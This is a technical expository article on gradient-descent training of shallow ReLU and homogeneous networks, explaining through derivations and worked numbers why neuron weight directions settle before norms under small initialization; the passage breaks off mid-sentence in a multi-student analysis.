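# Direction before norm in the gradient-descent training of shallow networks

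## Direction, norm and what it means for one to settle first

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the function fits some data. In a shallow network, the weights are grouped by neuron, and each group forms a vector with a direction and a length, or norm. Training can change either. When the weights start out very small, a neuron's vector often turns to its final direction while it is still tiny, and only then grows to its full length. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) described this pattern for one common kind of network in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. Theorists have since proved versions of it and found settings where it fails.

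The training algorithm updates every weight at every step by the same rule, so this order must come from that rule rather than being programmed in separately.

### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + a₂σ(⟨w₂, x⟩) + … + aₘσ(⟨wₘ, x⟩).

Each term is one neuron. Neuron j has a weight vector wⱼ with d entries, and ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ is its inner product with the input x, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the output weight aⱼ scales the neuron's contribution to the total and sets its sign. The most common activation in this literature is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

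The norm of a neuron is the length of its weight vector, ‖w‖, and its direction is the unit vector w̄ = w/‖w‖. Because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c, a ReLU neuron computes ‖w‖·max(0, ⟨w̄, x⟩) on input x. Its direction therefore determines which inputs it responds to, and its norm scales the response.

With most other activations, doubling the weights changes the shape of the response as well as its size. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, avoid this by writing each neuron as ‖v‖²σ(⟨v̄, x⟩), so that the norm controls only the size. The square matches the scaling of a ReLU network in which w and a train and grow together, where doubling both multiplies the output by four. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call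 a network two-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c². The power of c, called the homogeneity degree, is 2 when both layers of a ReLU network train and 1 when the output weights stay fixed.

Training lowers a measure of error, usually the square loss. This is the average of ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the value the network should produce. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights a small step downhill. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Most of the theorems concern gradient flow because differential equations are easier to solve than long chains of steps. Some theorems use the loss averaged over a finite data set, while others use the population loss, which is averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, as if data were unlimited. Online stochastic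 gradient descent (online SGD) uses one fresh example per step.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* that if the entries of w are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s, the norm of w is about s√d. Small entries therefore don't guarantee a small norm. With d = 10,000 and s = 0.01, for example, the norm is about 1. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, treat a norm of about 1 as standard initialization. At that scale, the network's output affects training from the first step, and the neurons influence one another through their joint prediction. Under small initialization, the norms start far below 1 and the output stays negligible compared with the target for a long time, so each neuron moves almost independently of the others.

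*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) contrasts small initialization with the "lazy" regime, which arises with larger starting weights. In that regime, the network can fit its data while its weights barely move. Their directions hardly change, so the question of whether direction or norm settles first hardly comes up.

### Targets with a known answer

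Checking whether a neuron has found the right direction requires a known target. Theorists provide one by training a student network to match a teacher network, which defines the target function. The two networks can differ in size, which affects training. In *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (2023), the teacher is one ReLU neuron, and a single surplus neuron in the student is enough to slow convergence exponentially.

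A one-neuron teacher is an example of a single-index target, a function that depends on the input through one direction only:

f(x) = g(⟨u, x⟩),

where u is a unit vector and g is any function of one variable. A multi-index target depends on a few directions. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write it as

f(x) = g(Lx),

where the matrix L has r rows, with r usually much smaller than d. A sum of r teacher neurons, σ(⟨u₁, x⟩) + … + σ(⟨uᵣ, x⟩), has this form. The student does not know the directions u and has to find them. Its progress shows in the overlap m = ⟨w̄, u⟩, the cosine of the angle between a student neuron and a target direction. An overlap of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle.

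The inputs are usually standard Gaussian, so each coordinate of x is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution doesn't change under rotation, so the target's directions are the only special ones. For the same reason, the average of a product such as σ(⟨w̄, x⟩)σ(⟨u, x⟩) depends only on the overlap between the two vectors.

A student with a random initial direction starts almost at a right angle to the target. If we rotate the axes so that u is the first one, the overlap is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so each averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. A typical overlap is therefore about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000, where the angle is roughly 89.4 degrees. The chance of a random start with a sizeable overlap shrinks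 exponentially with the dimension.

How much the gradient can do with so small an overlap depends on the shape of the target, and Hermite polynomials are the tool for working this out. In normalized form the first few are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, h₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

Any reasonable activation is a weighted sum of them, σ = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Under Gaussian inputs, the average of hⱼ(⟨w̄, x⟩)hₖ(⟨u, x⟩) is zero when j and k differ, and is mᵏ when they are equal. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, use this to write down the whole loss for a unit-norm student that has the same activation as its unit-norm teacher. The average squared error, leaving noise aside, is

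2[c₁²(1 − m) + c₂²(1 − m²) + c₃²(1 − m³) + …].

A problem in thousands of dimensions is now a function of one number, m. When m is tiny, the slope of this function comes almost entirely from the first term with a non-zero coefficient. The degree k of that term is the information exponent, and the slope near the start is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹.

| Target function of z | Information exponent k | mᵏ⁻¹ at m = 0.01 (d = 10,000) |
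|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, z) | 1 | 1 |
| z² | 2 | 0.01 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 0.0001 |
| h₄(z) | 4 | 0.000001 |

The ReLU has exponent 1 because its first coefficient, the average of z·max(0, z), is ½. The plain cube z³ also has exponent 1, because it contains a multiple of h₁. Subtracting 3z removes that part and raises the exponent to 3. When the exponent is high, nearly all of training is a search phase in which the overlap stays near its random starting value.

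The information exponent measures how hard a target is to learn for methods that correlate the labels y with functions of the input. Some targets are easier than their exponent suggests. Bruna and Hsu explain that transforming the labels before training can lower the exponent. The lowest value that any transformation can reach is the "generative exponent", and more elaborate algorithms can take advantage of this lower value.

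### Two times to compare

Neither direction nor norm ever stops changing completely, so we define when each one settles by a threshold. A neuron's turning time is when its overlap with a reference direction comes within a chosen tolerance of 1. A tolerance of 0.01 means an overlap of 0.99, or an angle of about 8 degrees. Its growing time is when its norm reaches a chosen fraction, say half, of the target scale, which is the norm the neuron needs to reproduce its share of the target. Direction settles before norm if the turning time comes before the growing time. For one ReLU student and a ReLU teacher of norm 1, the target scale is 1. In the model of Ren and colleagues, where the output grows with the square of the norm, a neuron needs a norm of √a to reproduce a term of strength a.

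The order holds if the turning time comes before the growing time. It holds strongly if the ratio of turning time to growing time goes to zero as the initialization shrinks. (For even activations such as z² or h₄, the directions u and −u do equally well, so one uses the size of the overlap and ignores its sign.)

In a small two-dimensional example, Kumar and Haupt trained 20 neurons with a squared ReLU activation on 50 inputs, from starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.00001. Over 50,000 steps, the angles of the neurons changed a lot and then converged, while the norms stayed small and the loss barely moved. Every neuron reached its turning time during the run, but none had yet reached its growing time.

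Even when the strong version holds, the gap between turning time and growing time is usually less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose that a neuron takes 3 units of time to turn, whatever its starting norm λ, and that its norm grows like λeᵗ towards a target scale of 1. The norm reaches half of that scale at time ln(0.5/λ). For λ = 0.01 this growing time is 3.9, so the ratio of turning time to growing time is about three quarters. For λ = 0.0001 the growing time is 8.5 and the ratio is 0.35. Even for λ = 0.00000001 the ratio is still 0.17. The ratio goes to zero only as fast as one over a logarithm, so at starting scales used in practice the two times may be fairly close.

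The timing also depends on which quantity is taken to its limit. Ren and colleagues study targets with information exponent above 2 and let the dimension d grow, with the starting norm equal to a fixed negative power of d. The search phase then lasts so long that everything after it looks instantaneous. Both the overlap and the norm are still tiny shortly before a critical time and have essentially reached their final values shortly after it. The norm still settles after the direction, but the ratio of the direction's settling time to the norm's is close to 1. If the dimension is fixed and only the starting norm shrinks, this ratio should go to zero, because the length of the search does not depend on the starting norm, while the growth afterwards takes time proportional to the logarithm of the starting norm's inverse. The limit of zero is calculated from the growth rate and is not part of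 their theorem.

### Which direction the neuron settles on

The definition does not specify the reference direction, which causes a good deal of confusion. Authors use "directional convergence" to describe quite different results.

In the strongest results, the direction the neuron reaches early is a true feature of the target. Ren and colleagues argue that, for a single target direction, the norm does not grow until the student's overlap with that direction is close to 1. The network has then found the right feature while its output is still almost zero, so the loss has barely changed.

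A neuron can also settle early on a direction that belongs to no teacher neuron. Li and colleagues train two ReLU students on a teacher made of two ReLU neurons at an angle of at most 90 degrees. From a small start, both students first turn towards the bisector, the direction halfway between the teachers, and grow there before splitting apart towards one teacher each. If the teachers are perpendicular, a student on the bisector has an overlap of just 0.71 with either of them. Before they split, the students approach a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall in some direction. Their norms at the saddle add up to about 1.5, against 2 for the teachers. If they share this equally, each has passed half of its target norm while still pointing along the bisector. Direction therefore settles before norm relative to the bisector, but after it relative to the teacher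 that the student ends up matching, so a claim about the order needs to specify which direction it means.

Other results cannot show whether direction or norm settles first, because their algorithms fix the norm. Ben Arous and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the norm of the hidden vector is known, and their algorithm rescales the student to length 1 after every step. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, also keep every neuron on the unit sphere. They train with a correlation loss, which measures only the agreement between each neuron and the target and leaves out the network's own output. Both papers establish how long turning takes, but there is no growth time to compare it with. Whether the turning time stays the same when the norm is free depends on how the norm affects the turning, which varies with the homogeneity degree.

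### The 2018 observation

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly asked why large networks so often learn simple functions. They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points, with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A network that large can fit those points in infinitely many ways, but from small starting weights it usually connected them with straight lines. When they multiplied the same random starting weights by a factor λ, the learned curve was irregular for λ near 0.8 and looked piecewise linear once λ was 0.1 or less.

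With a one-dimensional input and a bias (a constant added before the activation), every ReLU neuron has a kink, the input value at which it switches on. The kink's position depends only on the ratio of weight to bias, so we can follow the neurons' directions by tracking their kinks. In the experiment, the kinks slid along the line and gathered at a few shared positions while the loss stayed roughly constant, and the loss fell only afterwards.

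Maennel and colleagues treat the length and direction of each weight vector separately. When λ is very small, the time a neuron takes to come within a given angle of its final direction does not depend on λ, but the growth of its norm to a useful size is delayed by an amount proportional to log(1/λ). The direction therefore settles well before the norm. The training data determine the possible final directions, and there are finitely many of them however large the network is, which is why the paper's title uses the word "quantizes". The analysis has no teacher, so these directions may or may not match any underlying feature.

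They described the closing steps of their argument as a "physicist's proof". Boursier and Flammarion later replaced the heuristic parts with a theorem for ReLU networks that holds at a definite, non-zero initialization scale. Kumar and Haupt proved a related result for two-homogeneous networks in general.

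## How one gradient turns a neuron and lengthens it

At any moment, the gradient gives a neuron's weight vector a single velocity. The component along the vector changes its norm, and the perpendicular component changes its direction. While the weights are small, both components come from the slope of one simple function, so we can compare them.

### The loss near zero

Write the network as a sum of neurons, f(x) = φ(w₁; x) + … + φ(wₘ; x), where wⱼ now stands for all the trainable weights of neuron j. If the output weights stay fixed, this is the weight vector from before. If they train too, it has one more entry, aⱼ. Multiplying out the square loss gives

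average of ½(y − f)² = average of ½y² − [N(w₁) + … + N(wₘ)] + average of ½f²,

where N(w) is the average of y·φ(w; x).

N measures how well a neuron's output agrees with the target, and Kumar and Haupt call it the neural correlation function. It has the same homogeneity degree L as the neuron, so N(cw) = cᴸN(w). The average of ½f² contains the interactions between neurons. Each interaction is a product of two outputs, so it scales as c²ᴸ and is much smaller than the correlation when the weights are near zero. With L = 2 and norms of 0.01, one neuron's correlation is of order 0.0001 and the interaction of one pair is of order 0.00000001.

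However, a network with m neurons has about m² pairs. If r is the typical norm, the interactions can matter once m·rᴸ approaches 1. When L = 2, for example, 10,000 neurons of norm 0.01 are enough. Whether an initialization is small therefore depends on the number of neurons as well as their norms. Boursier and Flammarion divide each neuron's starting weights by √m, which keeps m·rᴸ small at any width.

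While the interactions are negligible, gradient flow reduces to

dw/dt = ∇N(w)

for each neuron separately. Some activations, such as tanh, are not homogeneous. For these, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, expand the correlation around zero weights and take L to be the degree of its leading term. For a tanh neuron with a trained output weight, this is usually 2, because tanh(z) is almost equal to z near zero.

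### Splitting the gradient

Let r be the neuron's norm and w̄ its direction, so that w = r·w̄. Because N is homogeneous of degree L, its gradient is homogeneous of degree L − 1, so ∇N(w) = rᴸ⁻¹∇N(w̄). Differentiating N(cw̄) = cᴸN(w̄) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's theorem, ⟨w̄, ∇N(w̄)⟩ = L·N(w̄).

The norm changes at the speed of the motion along w̄:

dr/dt = ⟨w̄, ∇N(w)⟩ = L·rᴸ⁻¹·N(w̄).

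The rest of the motion is sideways, and it turns a short vector more than a long one. Moving the tip sideways by 0.001 rotates a vector of length 0.01 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 1 by only 0.06 degrees. The turning speed is therefore the sideways speed divided by r:

dw̄/dt = rᴸ⁻²·∇⊥N(w̄).

Here ∇⊥N(w̄) = ∇N(w̄) − ⟨w̄, ∇N(w̄)⟩w̄ is the tangential gradient, the slope of N along the unit sphere.

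Kunin and colleagues derive the same two equations and explain the order by comparing the powers of r. When r is small, rᴸ⁻² is much larger than rᴸ⁻¹, so the direction moves much faster than the norm. This is true but a little misleading, because it compares the speed of an angle with the speed of a length that is itself tiny. A norm of 0.0001 that grows at a speed of 0.0001 is growing by 100% per unit of time. The relative growth rate is

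d(log r)/dt = L·rᴸ⁻²·N(w̄),

which has the same power of r as the turning speed. In relative terms, then, the norm grows about as quickly as the direction turns. It settles later because it has much further to go.

### A clock that removes the norm

We can make this precise by measuring time on a different clock, s, which runs at speed rᴸ⁻² relative to ordinary time (ds = rᴸ⁻²dt). Dividing both rates by rᴸ⁻² gives

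dw̄/ds = ∇⊥N(w̄) and d(log r)/ds = L·N(w̄).

The equation for the direction no longer contains the norm. On this clock, a neuron with a given starting direction follows the same path at the same speed whatever its norm, so the time S it needs to come within a given tolerance of its final direction does not depend on the starting norm r₀.

The time to grow depends on the initial norm r₀. To reach the target scale R, log r must increase by log(R/r₀). It grows at a rate of at most L·Nₘₐₓ, where Nₘₐₓ is the largest value of N on the unit sphere, so growth takes at least log(R/r₀)/(L·Nₘₐₓ). This lower bound increases without limit as r₀ shrinks toward zero, while the direction's settling time S stays the same. If r₀ is small enough, the direction must therefore settle before the norm reaches R. This also holds in ordinary time, because changing the time variable does not change the order of events.

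How small is small enough? While the neuron turns, its norm is multiplied by a factor

G = exp(L × the integral of N(w̄) from s = 0 to s = S),

which does not depend on r₀ either. The neuron finishes turning with norm G·r₀. Since the growing time is the moment when the norm reaches half of the target scale, the direction settles first if

G·r₀ < R/2.

The equations hold only while the outputs are small, so this condition is most reliable when G·r₀ is well below R.

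We can calculate G when the target is a single Hermite term, hₖ(⟨u, x⟩), and the student's activation contains the same term. In a model like that of Ren and colleagues, where the norm controls only the size of the output, N(w̄) = c·mᵏ for some positive constant c, with m the overlap. The equations become

dm/ds = c·k·mᵏ⁻¹(1 − m²) and d(log r)/ds = L·c·mᵏ.

Dividing the growth rate by the rate of change of the overlap removes the clock altogether, and integrating gives

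r/r₀ = [(1 − m₀²)/(1 − m²)]^(L/2k),

where m₀ is the starting overlap. Suppose that m₀ is close to 0 and that turning ends at m = 0.99. For L = 2, the norm grows about 50-fold during the turn if k = 1, but only 2.7-fold if k = 4. With a target scale of 1, the starting norm has to be below about 0.01 when k = 1 and below about 0.19 when k = 4.

The input dimension hardly affects this factor, although it can strongly affect how long the turn takes. The norm barely grows during a long search phase because its growth rate is proportional to mᵏ, which is even smaller than the mᵏ⁻¹ that slows the turning.

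Turning never lowers the correlation, since dN/ds = ‖∇⊥N(w̄)‖² ≥ 0. A neuron's relative growth rate with respect to s is L times its correlation, so a poorly aligned neuron grows slowly at first and faster as it turns.

### The homogeneity degree sets the timing

The argument so far works for any L, but the timing looks quite different once we return to ordinary time. For a simple illustration, suppose that L·N(w̄) equals 1 throughout, that turning takes one unit of s, and that the target scale is 1. (In reality N changes during the turn, and growth slows near the target.)

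| | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at time t | r₀ + t | r₀eᵗ | 1/(1/r₀ − t) |
| Turning time, r₀ = 0.01 | 0.017 | 1 | 63 |
| Growing time, r₀ = 0.01 | 0.49 | 3.9 | 98 |
| Ratio | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Turning time, r₀ = 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 1 | 6,300 |
| Growing time, r₀ = 0.0001 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 10,000 |
| Ratio | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

In every column, the neuron's norm is 2.7 times r₀ when it finishes turning. Measured by how small the neuron still is at that point, direction comes before norm equally clearly for all three degrees. The degrees differ in the share of training time spent turning.

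**L = 1** describes a ReLU neuron whose output weight stays fixed, as in the two-neuron model of Li and colleagues. The gradient does not weaken as the norm r shrinks, so the turning speed is proportional to 1/r. The norm grows at the steady rate N(w̄) and takes about the same time to reach the target from any small initial value r₀. The ratio of turning time to growing time is therefore proportional to r₀, and it falls much faster than for L = 2 as r₀ shrinks.

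With finite steps, the neuron can turn almost immediately. If the gradient has size 1, the step size is 0.01, and the neuron's norm is 0.0001, the first step is 100 times as long as the neuron. Gradient flow then describes the turn poorly, though the neuron still turns before it grows.

**L = 2.** The factor rᴸ⁻² equals 1, so s is ordinary time, which gives the fixed turning time and logarithmic growing time described earlier. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* gives an explicit version of the logarithm for a particular kind of classification data. With n training examples, h neurons and balanced starting weights of size ε, *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that the norms stay small at least until time

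(1/(4nXₘₐₓ))·log(1/(√h·ε)),

where Xₘₐₓ is the length of the longest input. Reducing ε from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 makes the weights 10,000 times smaller but, for a network of moderate width, only a little more than doubles this period.

When L is above 2, as it is for a squared ReLU with a trained output weight (L = 3), turning and growing are both very slow near zero because both rates contain a positive power of r. A lemma in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) shows that, for the gradient flow of any homogeneous function, multiplying the starting weights by δ multiplies the whole trajectory by δ and stretches time by a factor of 1/δᴸ⁻², leaving the final direction unchanged.

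Turning takes longer by this factor, and so does nearly all of the growth. As r₀ shrinks, the ratio of turning time to growing time therefore approaches a fixed number below 1, which is 0.63 in the example. The order holds, but not in the strong sense defined earlier, which requires the ratio to go to zero. Kunin and colleagues prove a matching result for degrees of 2 and above. They rescale time so that growth takes about one unit, and find that alignment becomes instantaneous in the limit of small weights only when L = 2.

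The reason is that growth accelerates sharply. In the L = 3 column, each doubling of the norm takes half as long as the one before, so the neuron spends most of its time near its starting size. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) proves that, for smooth networks with L above 2, the weights stay within a constant multiple of δ for a time proportional to 1/δᴸ⁻². By the end of that time, either the direction has nearly converged or the weights have shrunk almost to zero.

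### Why the two layers stay balanced

When both layers of a ReLU network train, L is 2 and the direction in the equations above is that of the combined vector (w, a). We usually want the direction of the hidden weights w alone. How fast w turns depends on how a compares with ‖w‖.

Let D be the average of (y − f(x))·x over the inputs, counting inputs that leave the neuron inactive as zero. Gradient flow gives

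dw/dt = aD and da/dt = ⟨w, D⟩.

Therefore ‖w‖² and a² both change at the rate 2a⟨w, D⟩, so their difference a² − ‖w‖² stays constant. Because D contains the network's actual error, this holds throughout training, not only near zero. If |a| = ‖w‖ at the start, which is called a balanced initialization, the two remain equal throughout training.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for every hidden neuron in linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU networks of any depth, under any differentiable loss. It reflects a symmetry of the network, since doubling w and halving a leaves the neuron's output unchanged, and the loss therefore has no slope along that rescaling. If the activation has degree L − 1 rather than 1, Kunin and colleagues note that the conserved quantity is (L − 1)a² − ‖w‖². With finite steps, this quantity is only approximately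 conserved.

In a balanced ReLU neuron, we can replace a with ±‖w‖, where the sign is that of the output weight. The equations for the hidden weights become

dw̄/dt = ±(D − ⟨D, w̄⟩w̄) and d(log‖w‖)/dt = ±⟨D, w̄⟩,

as Maennel and colleagues found. A short weight vector is easier to turn, but its output weight is small too, which weakens the push on it. The two effects cancel exactly.

Without balance, the turning speed has an extra factor:

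dw̄/dt = (a/‖w‖)(D − ⟨D, w̄⟩w̄).

If |a| = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 0.001, the hidden weights at first turn 100 times faster than in a balanced neuron with the same D. If we swap the two values, the weights turn 100 times slower. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) call a start with the larger output weight "upstream" and one with the larger hidden weights "downstream". They solve a single linear neuron exactly. When it starts far downstream, its magnitude adjusts first and its direction follows slowly, which reverses the usual order.

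Small weights can start out unbalanced. If a = 0.02 and ‖w‖ = 0.01, then a² − ‖w‖² = 0.0003. By the time ‖w‖ reaches 1, a is about 1.00015, so the layers are nearly balanced. But the neuron turns early, when a/‖w‖ is still near 2.

The general argument still holds with this kind of imbalance. The ratio of a to ‖w‖ is part of the direction of the combined vector (w, a), so shrinking both layers together doesn't change the path of that direction. An unbalanced start changes the turning time S, but S still doesn't depend on the starting norm. The argument stops applying only if the imbalance a² − ‖w‖² stays large while the network's output starts near zero. One layer must then be large and the other tiny, so the weights as a whole are not small.

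The sign of the output weight a determines which way D pushes the hidden weights w. If |a| is at least ‖w‖ at the start, a cannot reach zero unless w does too, and Boursier and Flammarion use this condition to keep the sign of a fixed. If ‖w‖ is larger at the start, a can pass through zero and change sign, which reverses the push.

### Where the argument stops

A neuron grows only while N(w̄) is positive, and shrinks while it is negative. Turning raises N, so some neurons shrink at first and grow later, but others never reach a positive value. For example, if all the target values are positive, a ReLU neuron with a negative output weight has negative correlation wherever it is active, so it cannot grow while its output weight stays negative. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on every training example has no gradient, so it neither turns nor grows.

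The equations also become inaccurate once the network's output is comparable to the target. In the rescaled equations of Kumar and Haupt, the neglected term is smaller than the rest by a factor of order δᴸ, so it is tiny at first but matters as the output nears the target's scale. For L above 2, a growing neuron in the simplified equations reaches infinite norm in finite time. In the real network, the error y − f shrinks as the neuron grows, which slows and then stops the growth.

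The shrinking error can also change the direction a neuron turns toward. N measures agreement with y, but training depends on the residual, which is y minus the network's output. As one neuron grows, it changes the residual for all the others, and a neuron whose direction had settled may start to turn again. The two student neurons in Li and colleagues' work do this when they leave the bisector. We can therefore use the small-weight argument to predict a neuron's direction when it starts to grow, but not always its final direction.

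A single student neuron with Gaussian inputs avoids this problem if its output weight stays fixed. It has no other neurons to interact with, and the average of ½f² depends only on its norm because the input distribution is the same in every direction. This term therefore slows the neuron's growth without turning it. The equation for the direction is then exact at every norm, which makes it possible to solve the whole course of training for one ReLU neuron.

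## One ReLU neuron: a complete calculation

Suppose the teacher is one ReLU neuron whose weight vector v has norm 1, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The student is also one ReLU neuron, with its output weight fixed at 1. We can solve gradient flow exactly here, so we know the student's angle and norm at every moment and can compare their timing.

### Two equations and their solution

Weihang Xu and Simon Du start from a closed formula for the gradient in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, and credit the formula to Safran and Shamir (2018). For one student w at an angle of θ radians to v, it gives

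dw/dt = −½w + ((π − θ)/2π)·v + (sin θ/2π)·w̄.

The term −½w comes from the student's own output and shortens w without turning it. The term in v pulls the student towards the teacher, with a coefficient equal to the fraction of inputs that activate both neurons. The last term lengthens the student along its current direction.

Only the pull towards v can turn the student. The teacher vector has a component cos θ along w̄ and a component sin θ at right angles to it. Splitting the motion in the same way, as in the general polar equations, gives the norm r and the angle θ:

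dr/dt = ½[g(θ) − r], where g(θ) = [(π − θ)cos θ + sin θ]/π,

dθ/dt = −(π − θ)sin θ/(2πr).

The norm always moves towards g(θ), the norm that minimizes the loss at the current angle. At 90 degrees g is 1/π, or about 0.32, and it rises to 1 as the angle falls to zero. A student that stayed at 90 degrees would stop growing at about a third of its target norm. The angle decreases from any starting value below 180 degrees, and at a given angle its rate of decrease is proportional to 1/r, as expected for L = 1.

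These equations have an exact consequence:

r sin θ/(π − θ) = C e^(−t/2),

where the starting norm and angle set the constant C. To check it, take the logarithm of the left side and differentiate. The three contributions are

- from r: −½ + [(π − θ)cos θ + sin θ]/(2πr)
- from sin θ: −(π − θ)cos θ/(2πr)
- from 1/(π − θ): −sin θ/(2πr).

Everything with r in the denominator cancels, which leaves −½.

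We can now use this relation to remove r from the equation for the angle. The result is d(cot θ)/dt = e^(t/2)/(2πC), and integrating it gives

cot θ = cot θ(0) + (e^(t/2) − 1)/(πC).

Xu and Du do not state this solution, but it follows directly from their gradient.

r sin θ is the length of the student's sideways component, the part of w at right angles to the teacher v. From a start at 90 degrees, π − θ can only rise from π/2 to π, so the sideways component can at most double. The neuron turns by adding length along v rather than by losing its sideways component, so when that component is tiny, a tiny added length is enough.

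### Working the numbers

Take r(0) = 0.001 and θ(0) = 90 degrees. Then C = 0.001/(π/2) = 0.000637, so πC = 0.002 and

cot θ = 500(e^(t/2) − 1).

The angle reaches 0.1 radian, or about 5.7 degrees, when its cotangent is 9.967. This requires e^(t/2) = 1.0199, so t = 0.0395. The norm is then 0.000637 × 0.980 × 3.042/0.0998 = 0.0190.

Later in the norm's growth, the angle is so small that the relation reduces to r ≈ 1 − e^(−t/2). The norm therefore reaches 0.9 when e^(−t/2) = 0.1, at t = 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.61.

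| Time | Angle | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.001 |
| 0.002 | 63° | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 22° | 0.0047 |
| 0.0395 | 5.7° | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 2.2° | 0.048 |
| 1.39 | 0.11° | 0.50 |
| 4.61 | 0.013° | 0.90 |

With the first section's thresholds of 0.99 for the overlap and half the target norm for the norm, the turning time is 0.028 and the growing time is 1.39, a ratio of about 0.02. The starting angle makes little difference to this comparison. The angle reaches 0.1 radian at time 0.024 when it starts at 60 degrees, and at time 0.054 when it starts at 120 degrees. The input dimension does not appear in the equations.

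The starting norm matters much more, as these starts at 90 degrees show:

| Starting norm | Time when θ = 0.1 | Norm at that time | Time when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 1.48 |

From a starting norm of 0.1, the student reaches half its target norm before its angle falls to 0.1 radian. In general, if the student starts at 90 degrees with a small norm r(0), its angle is about 2r(0) radians when its norm reaches one half. Direction therefore settles before norm only if our tolerance for the angle is larger than about 2r(0).

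*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) derives the corresponding equations for the case where the output weight also trains. They contain the same g(θ), but the two speeds now depend on the imbalance between the layers, a² − ‖w‖². For large positive D, the time to align is proportional to 1/D when the imbalance is D and to D when it is −D. In the negative case, the size of the neuron's output adjusts while its direction hardly moves.

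The guarantee that the student always matches the teacher can also fail when the bias and output weight are trainable and the data are finite. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) reports simulations of this setting in which students that started at too large an angle from the teacher rotated away from it. No student whose output weight started with the wrong sign matched the teacher.

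### Several students and one teacher

Xu and Du mainly study a student network with n neurons, all with output weight 1, that learns the same single teacher. The student matches the teacher exactly if all its neurons point along v and their norms add up to 1. The entries of each starting weight vector are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With high probability, every starting norm is then between ½σ√d and 2σ√d, and every starting angle is between 60 and 120 degrees.

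Their proof follows the angles θᵢ and one further quantity,

H = 1 − (h₁ + … + hₙ),

where hᵢ is the length of student i's component along v. H is the length still missing along the teacher's direction. It starts near 1 and has to fall to zero.

In Phase 1, the students turn. Let η be the step size, t the number of steps and ε₁ a chosen tolerance. Xu and Du prove that during this phase

½σ√d ≤ ‖wᵢ(t)‖ ≤ 2σ√d + 2ηt

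and

sin²(θᵢ(t)/2) − ε₁² ≤ (1 + ηt/(2σ√d))^(−1/24) · [sin²(θᵢ(0)/2) − ε₁²].

The phase lasts on the order of ε₁²/(nη) steps. This is short enough to keep every norm at or below the order of ε₁²/n, but by the end every angle is at most 4ε₁. The student neurons interact so weakly at this stage that each one approximately follows the one-neuron equations. Once an angle is very small, however, even these weak interactions can disturb it, so the bound on the angles is of order ε₁ and not zero.

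The power −1/24 gives a much slower decay than the exact solution for one student, in which sin²(θ/2) falls roughly as 1/t² during the later part of the turn. The right side of the bound falls to ε₁² only when ηt exceeds the starting norm by a factor of about ε₁⁻⁴⁸. Since ηt is at most of order ε₁²/n in this phase, the starting norm σ√d must be at most of order ε₁⁵⁰/n.

The later phases need ε₁ to be of order n^(−84.5), so the final theorem requires

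σ√d = O(n^(−4226)) and η = O(σ²d/n¹⁶⁹).

For two students, n^(−4226) is about 10^(−1272), which is too small a weight to store as an ordinary floating-point number. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, but they are little guide to what training needs in practice. *How Gradient Descent Balances Features* (Zhu, Liu and Cevher, 2025), a follow-up that allows several teachers, improves the power to −1/8 for one teacher. However, its full theorem needs stricter conditions on the initialization and the step size than Xu and Du's.

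In Phase 2, the students grow. Because they all point almost along v, the gradient of each one is close to ½(w₁ + … + wₙ − v). Every student therefore receives nearly the same push, and its component along v grows by about ηH/2 per step. The missing length shrinks by n times that amount:

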